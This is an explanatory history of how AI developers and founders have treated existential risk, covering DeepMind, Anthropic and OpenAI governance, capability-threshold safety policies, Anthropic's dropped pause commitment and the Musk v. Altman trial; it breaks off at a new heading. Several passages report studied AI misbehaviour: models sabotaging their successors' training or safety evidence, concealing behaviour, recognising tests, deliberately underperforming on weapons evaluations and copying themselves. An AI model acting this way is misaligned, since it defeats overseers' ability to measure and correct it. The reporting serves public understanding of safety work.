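OpenAI's founders did not mention human extinction when they announced their laboratory in 2015. Four years earlier, a founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google now owns, had discussed the probability of extinction on a public forum. Other developers differ just as much in how openly they discuss the risk. Since 2023, several of them have also tried to write rules, based on this risk, for when a model needs stronger safeguards.

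### Google DeepMind

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He already knew people around Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, whose Canadian arm had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research on machine intelligence. He ended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by arguing that careful preparation for a superintelligent machine might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In August 2010 he and Hassabis spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and on that trip they met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

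In June 2011 Legg answered written questions from Alexander Kruel, who posted the exchange on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started. Legg gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028. Asked how likely such a machine was to wipe out humanity within about a year, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted anyone had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

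Legg was writing for readers who already worried about AI, but he had little to gain commercially from alarming them, since DeepMind was small and had no product to sell. The exchange is therefore good evidence of what one founder believed, but weaker evidence about the company, whose early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google DeepMind now gives its aim as "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Legg's views have changed very little. In September 2026 he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and insisted that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

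When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership or any of its decisions. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Outsiders cannot check the terms, but if the report is right, the founders negotiated over a technology that did not yet exist when they could have asked for something else, which suggests they took the prospect seriously. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's long-running bid for more legal independence.

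DeepMind set out its fullest treatment of the danger in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper of more than a hundred pages by Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Legg. They were concerned with harms big enough to "significantly harm humanity". Existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" were their clear example, and they left society to decide which lesser harms also count as severe. They divided the sources of harm into four:

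- misuse, where a person directs the AI to do damage
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's wishes
- mistakes, where the AI does damage without realising it
- structural risks, which arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault

The paper is mostly about misuse and misalignment. To guard against misalignment, the researchers proposed that developers try to train a model that shares their aims, then monitor and restrict it as though the training had failed. They set structural risks aside because a developer cannot fix those by changing its own model. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves out much of what the third wave of existential risk researchers cared about.

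### Anthropic's purpose and who can enforce it

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They registered it as a public benefit corporation, which must state a public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) found successive versions of Anthropic's statement among documents that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 the founders promised to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace those words with "the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording is compatible with longtermism, but many companies with no interest in philosophy also claim to think about the long term.

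Anthropic was more explicit in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an essay on why the company exists. It observed that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power, and concluded that very capable systems may arrive soon. It warned that nobody knows how to train such systems to behave well reliably, and that a failure could be catastrophic if a system pursued dangerous goals or made mistakes where the stakes were high. Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the problem was, and described three possibilities. If safety was easy, the main worries would be misuse and social disruption. If it was hard but solvable, research like Anthropic's could make the difference. If it was practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and persuade the world to stop building these systems.

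In the third case, safety is impossible. Anthropic acknowledged that, until very powerful systems exist, such a world might look like one in which safety is easy. The company, which was itself training AI systems, was restating Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field can publish its safety methods, attract the best recruits and push rivals to copy it. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

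Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors from overriding the company's purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect and remove a majority of its directors through a special class of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists the trustees' expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

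The Trust's power has been less complete in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong contributor loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October 2026, four of which belonged to the Trust. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement governing the Trust was not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

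The share sale gave the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them. He also called the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The purpose clause supports his view, since it obliges the directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and the benefit of humanity, without ranking them.

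### Existential risk in a share prospectus

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the organisation shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX, which Ortutay treats as a rival, had 38 pages of them out of more than 250.

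The length of Anthropic's section on risks proves little. Lawyers tend to list everything, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned investors about. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section runs to about 69,800 words, and much of it concerns ordinary matters such as computing contracts and keeping staff. The specific mechanisms it describes are more informative. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. If those models were misaligned, they could damage that research or the training of their successors. The company also warned that its ability to measure alignment might decline, because models were getting better at concealing what they were doing.

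Mills called these the wildest risk factors in history, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was understating the danger, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. They were judging the warning by different standards. It is extreme compared with other companies' filings, but rather mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Investors would not guess from a phrase like "could pose" that the chief executive thought the risk was that high.

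### Other developers

Elon Musk had warned about extinction for years when he launched xAI in 2023, yet he gave the company the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". He argued that this goal was a safety measure, since a maximally curious AI would want to keep humans around as an interesting part of the universe. It is hard to see why curiosity would reliably have that effect, since people find many things interesting without protecting them.

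Ilya Sutskever, who in 2023 had co-signed OpenAI's warning about extinction, left to found Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build nothing else until they had a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not hurry them. They also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They wrote their announcement as if readers already knew why a superintelligence might be unsafe.

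Meta's leaders were openly sceptical of existential risk. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone but acknowledged that it would raise "novel safety concerns". Microsoft's mission, to empower every person and organisation to achieve more, predates the current wave of AI and does not mention danger. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who joined Microsoft in 2024, announced a "humanist superintelligence" team there in 2025 and wanted its systems to stay within limits that people set.

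The Chinese developer DeepSeek says on social media that its purpose is to unravel "the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and answer essential questions "with long-termism". Here "long-termism" is probably the Chinese business term for patience, not the philosophical doctrine, and so not a reference to existential risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, is closer to the Western safety field. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI that covers deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

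### How a capability threshold works

No developer can find out by trial and error whether a model will end humanity. Anthropic's answer, in September 2023, was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Instead of estimating the chance of a disaster, the company looks for an ability that the disaster would require. The original version worked in four steps:

1. Name a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.
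2. Test new models for it at regular intervals, and leave a margin so that the warning comes early.
3. Fix in advance the safeguards that a model with this capability needs. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, hold back the model or stop training more powerful ones until they are.

Anthropic's original safety policy had force because it could stop the company from training new models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

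In May 2025, Anthropic turned on the safeguards for ASL-3, the level of its safety policy relevant to biological weapons. These included software that screens what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic acted as a precaution, because it could not tell whether its models had reached the threshold for that level. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that passing these tests did not show the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

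The threshold for automated research is the closest to Good's intelligence explosion. Anthropic added it in October 2024, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at the point where a model could make AI progress twice as fast as it was from 2018 to 2024.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised version, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, the High level is roughly equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test of the Critical level is whether a model delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, so a laboratory could be well past it without reaching OpenAI's Critical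 level.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect them. By September 2026 Google had added tracked levels below the critical ones for weapons and misalignment, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+*. These lower levels give the company a formal signal before a model reaches a critical one. Later that month Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check on whether the model noticed it was being tested for weapons knowledge and deliberately did badly.

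### Which scenarios became tests

The table compares the three policies at comparable stages. "Under study" means that OpenAI listed the capability for research but did not require safeguards for it.

| Route to catastrophe | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Two thresholds | Threshold | Threshold |
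| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI speeding up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI sabotaging or evading its overseers | Threshold | Under study | Provisional threshold |
| AI copying itself and surviving unaided | None (had one in 2023) | Under study | None (had one in 2024) |
| Mass manipulation | None | None (had one in 2023) | Threshold |
| Permanent tyranny | None | None | None |
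| Gradual loss of human influence | None | None | None |

Developers' safety policies kept only the scenarios in which a single model does something testers can look for. Good's intelligence explosion became a measure of research speed, and the treacherous turn became Anthropic's threshold for "high-stakes sabotage", which covers systems that could secretly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

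Test scores alone cannot settle whether a model has crossed a sabotage threshold, because a model capable of sabotage might also behave well when tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore uses eight main claims to argue that the risk is acceptable. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that severe, undetected misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support the second of these, but two of them conclude only that a possibility is "somewhat unlikely". The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, so the treacherous turn remains a caveat to its argument.

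Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as grounds for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded this ability to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described were dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards.

The last two rows of the table belong to the half of Bostrom's definition that concerns lost potential. These risks depend on what governments, companies and voters do with AI, so nobody can assess them by examining a single model. Anthropic comes closest to addressing the danger of tyranny in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it proposes controls strict enough to stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing its models.

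The word "existential" has mostly disappeared from developers' safety policies, though their definitions still cover existential risk. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's first framework defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people, and included existential risk in that category. A company can apply such a policy faithfully without deciding whether extinction is plausible.

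### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the fourth step. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to convince anyone else that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress in Washington. One company also could not achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels so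 loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is plausible, but a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it holds even when stopping would hurt the developer. The same argument was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and its competitors' behaviour since then has been hardly surprising.

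Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any laboratory were worthless, and others asked why a competitor should promise something that Anthropic would not. Anthropic and its two main competitors had already said that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether others did the same. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

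An appendix to the new policy keeps a limited form of the pause. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, promised to stop only when another developer was ahead, so it did not cover a race that OpenAI was leading.

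Anthropic replaced the old rule with public reporting. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, obtain outside review in some cases, and grade itself against a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Such goals can work. In February, for example, Anthropic set out to build an automated method for breaking its own safeguards that would perform as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to attempt this, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. But this research project also improved the product, and a goal would be harder to meet if it meant losing the company's lead.

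That case came close to arising within the year. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, changing the threshold for automated research among other passages. In November the evaluation group METR published an outside review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

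On 10 November Anthropic told the securities regulator that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if the company reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, but the new policy did not.

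On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build better ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei proposed a longer wait for legislation, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much Anthropic is prepared to do alone. Amodei still rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not name a test that would show this, whereas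 the 2023 policy did.

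## What founders wrote in private and said in court

Mission statements record what several people agreed to publish. A lawsuit has also made public some of what OpenAI's founders wrote in private. Elon Musk sued Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company in 2024, and later Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity he helped fund into a business. The documents released in the case include emails, texts and pages of Brockman's diary. The earliest emails date from May 2015, seven months before the founders announced OpenAI.

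The litigants chose most of this material. Musk's lawyers attached emails to their filings, and OpenAI responded by publishing others on its website in March and December 2024. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required lawyers to publish admitted exhibits each day during the trial in spring 2026. Emails that helped neither side probably remain unpublished, and several of the published ones are partly redacted. The emails are still better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them at the time rather than a decade later. But the founders were not necessarily candid in them. In 2015 Altman was trying to win over Musk, a very rich donor who already feared AI, so he had good reason to write about safety.

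### Who had read Bostrom

Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* before they discussed starting a laboratory. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and praised the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk shared a stage with Bostrom at an effective altruism conference in August 2015. It is less certain whether Altman had met Bostrom by then.

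There is less evidence about the other two leading founders, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In January 2016 Sutskever used the term "hard takeoff", which Bostrom's readers would have recognised, but he was summarising someone else's blog post and could have taken the term from it.

Altman warned of extinction publicly, in a post on his own blog, ten months before he helped to launch OpenAI. The launch announcement did not mention extinction. His public message changed when he began writing for an organisation, so his case does not fit a simple contrast between private fear and public optimism.

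### "A Manhattan Project for AI"

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Under his proposal, a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up, and the project would support regulation. (Tech Emails, a website that collects business correspondence, has the message.) Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

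Altman's case depended on the claim that people could not stop AI, and he gave no argument for it. If people could stop AI or slow it down, a new laboratory would mainly add a competitor. His comparison to the Manhattan Project illustrates the danger of relying on such a claim. Many scientists joined that project because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, and later learned that the Germans had not come close. OpenAI's leaders relied on a similar premise in 2023, when they argued that stopping superintelligence might take something like global surveillance.

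A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator shares, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Although the plan was meant to empower individuals, those five would decide whenever it was unclear how to use the technology "for the good of the world". Musk answered, "Agree on all."

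That autumn Altman proposed procedures for enforcing the safety requirement. In October he suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board of directors to consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk objected to the proposed corporate structure but did not comment on the rule.

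The proposed veto in the bylaws is the strongest evidence that Altman's talk of safety was more than a sales pitch. Assurances alone might have satisfied a donor, and a veto could have held the laboratory back. The founders did not mention a veto when they announced OpenAI three weeks later. In 2025, while two attorneys general were negotiating over its restructuring, OpenAI accepted a committee with the power to halt releases.

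### Drafting the mission

Musk was blunter in November 2015 than OpenAI was in December. According to The Verge, he told Altman that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", even if it meant less time for Tesla and SpaceX. He suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, to convey the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". When Altman proposed a name connected with Alan Turing, Musk liked the idea as long as the name did not "sound too ominous", and he wanted to avoid echoing the Turing test because that might suggest they were replacing humans.

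The founders also chose their words for an audience. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement and wrote that he did not want to "pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. His priority was to appeal to researchers, or at least to those they wanted to hire. Musk wanted to appeal more to the general public because he saw value in having people root for them. But on 8 December Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent, and sent his own opening paragraphs. Altman returned a revision about an hour later.

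| Version | Who should have AI | What recruits should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 8 December | Power "not overly concentrated" | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" |
| Altman, 8 December | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | The same |
| Published, 11 December | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | "the work is difficult" |

Musk's draft already had the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and the published version kept that phrase. Both drafts warned against concentrated power, which the published version replaced with a hope for wide distribution. Neither draft contains the word "safe", so somebody added "safely" in the last three days or carried it over from another draft. The word was later deleted from OpenAI's website.

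The founders could restate their fears as hopes without lying, since a person who fears that a few people will control AI can honestly say that everyone should share it. But readers cannot tell from "benefit humanity" that Musk and Altman both thought failure could end the human species.

The line about pay came from OpenAI's competition with DeepMind for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to salaries of $175,000.

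The Verge's list describes articles of incorporation from 8 December 2015 that give OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The 2018 Charter uses this language, but nothing like it appears in the drafts Musk and Altman exchanged that day in 2015. The wording may come from a later amendment, so it is poor evidence of what the founders intended in 2015.

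### How open OpenAI meant to be

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message from a correspondent whose name the court papers conceal. The writer warned that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post that made the case. Sutskever summarised the argument for the others:

1. Suppose there is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly.
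2. Suppose also that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. A laboratory that publishes everything then makes it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build the unsafe kind.
4. That system takes off before anyone can respond.

Sutskever accepted the conclusion, at least for the future, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message. Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being he favoured sharing everything, "for recruitment purposes".

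The exchange took place three weeks after the launch. OpenAI nevertheless promised openness in its tax return for 2016 and gave no hint that it might stop sharing. However, the founders did not keep their reservation entirely secret. In March 2016, Brockman got Musk's approval for an answer to *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He left out Sutskever's frank remark about recruitment.

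The email is evidence against the charge that OpenAI invented the safety argument for secrecy later, when it had products to protect. It also shows that openness was partly a way to recruit from the start. Both sides could use it in court, which may be why it became one of the best-known messages in the case.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Musk's anxiety about DeepMind grew after OpenAI launched. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By December he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been the wrong move, because people at OpenAI did not feel enough urgency.

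By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed far more money than donors were likely to give, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, recorded that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. A table of proposed shareholdings gave him 51.2%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

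In an email on 20 September with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said he had denied wanting this but had shown during the talks that control mattered a great deal to him. They described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could become such a dictator, and they argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become one. They also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

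Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until his co-founders firmly committed to staying with the non-profit. He left the board in February 2018 after telling them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposing, as one remedy, that Tesla expand its AI work. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind. He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis", according to the version of the email published by Tech Emails. Another public version redacts the name.

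Such a dictatorship would count as an existential risk in Bostrom's sense if AI made it permanent. The founders did not say explicitly whether they meant a permanent one, although Musk imagined a board that "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Developers later left tyranny out of their safety thresholds.

### Sorting the motives

Fear of extinction alone does not explain why OpenAI's founders started a laboratory. DeepMind already existed, and its co-founder Shane Legg shared that fear. Someone who cared only about extinction could have tried to make DeepMind safer. The founders also had to believe that the people at Google were the wrong ones to trust. In their emails, they express that belief more often than any worry about machines escaping control, and they offer little evidence for the claim that Hassabis wanted to rule others.

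Opposition to concentrated power is hard to tell apart from rivalry, because keeping Google from controlling AGI and beating Google to it called for the same actions. In the 2017 negotiations, the two motives conflicted. Brockman and Sutskever believed that working with Musk gave them their best chance of success, but they still applied the argument against dictatorship to him in an email, which suggests they meant it. They also had large shareholdings at stake, and they admitted in the same email that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions.

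Recruitment shaped how the founders described the laboratory and how much of their research they shared, though it does not explain why they wanted a laboratory. This evidence suggests that the mild tone of the 2015 announcement was due more to its intended readers than to any lack of alarm among its writers.

### Musk's account in court

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days, Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and, according to Fortune (2026), traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder. By Musk's account, reported in *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence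 survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and arrived at "an open-source nonprofit".

The quarrel itself has some support, since The New York Times had reported in 2023 that party guests witnessed it. Musk's story is weaker as an account of OpenAI's origins. The newspaper placed the quarrel at his birthday party in July 2015, after he had written "Agree on all" in reply to Altman's plan. His biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013, which would fit the story better but leaves a gap of two years before the plan. Altman's first email already included the idea of a non-profit. In November 2015 Musk wrote that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better, though in another email that month he favoured an independent charity. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned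 him about his early emails on the subject.

Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. He had expressed this fear for more than ten years, so his commercial interest doesn't make it insincere, but it does make him an unreliable guide to how much the fear explains his actions.

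### Why the jury heard no expert on extinction

Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, to testify about the dangers of AI. He offered four opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks without more work on understanding and controlling it, that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three and excluded the last.

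Her reasons were about evidence. Russell had supported the last opinion by citing other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those figures as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said. The judge also thought that such unsupported numbers would prejudice the jury far more than inform it. Estimates based on personal judgement, such as Toby Ord's, would be hard to admit under this standard in any court.

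On 30 April Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried to show a slide that mentioned catastrophic risk without giving a probability, arguing that the judge had barred only the probabilities. She ruled that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all, because the case concerned a breach of charitable trust. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said, according to Local News Matters. Molo said it was ironic that a company supposedly devoted to safety wanted to keep the jury from hearing about extinction, and insisted that the risk was real. "I believe that you believe that," the judge replied, and added that his client was building the same technology.

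An expert could therefore tell jurors that developers had reason to race despite the risks, but not how much might be lost. OpenAI's Charter also doesn't say how much might be lost. The ruling was reasonable for a dispute about donations, but it prevented the trial from testing whether fear of extinction had been a good reason to found OpenAI.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial also did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to the American Bazaar, Musk's claims failed if the harm he complained of had taken place before 5 August 2021 on the first count, 5 August 2022 on the second, and 14 November 2021 on the third.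 In September 2020, before all three dates, Musk had written on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and Microsoft's lawyer read this back to him in court.

According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations. The verdict is therefore not a finding on whether OpenAI kept to its founding purpose. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, said the trial did not answer the central question of how far a non-profit may restructure after making commitments to its donors and the public. The documents might not have settled the question either. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted that neither side had produced a "smoking-gun document", and the judge said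 the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result created "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Appeals there often take a year or more, and the judgment stands for now. He would first have to overturn the finding on timing, for which the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" (The Ringer, 2026). If he succeeded, there would probably be another trial, and only then would a jury possibly decide what the founders' promises required.

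## Interviews, funding and staffing records

The court papers show how a few founders came to worry about AI, but most people who now work on AI safety never met them. Sociologists have interviewed some of these people and studied the forums where they gather, and funders have published records of many of their grants. These sources help trace how the idea of existential risk reached universities, developers and government offices.

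### How the community grows

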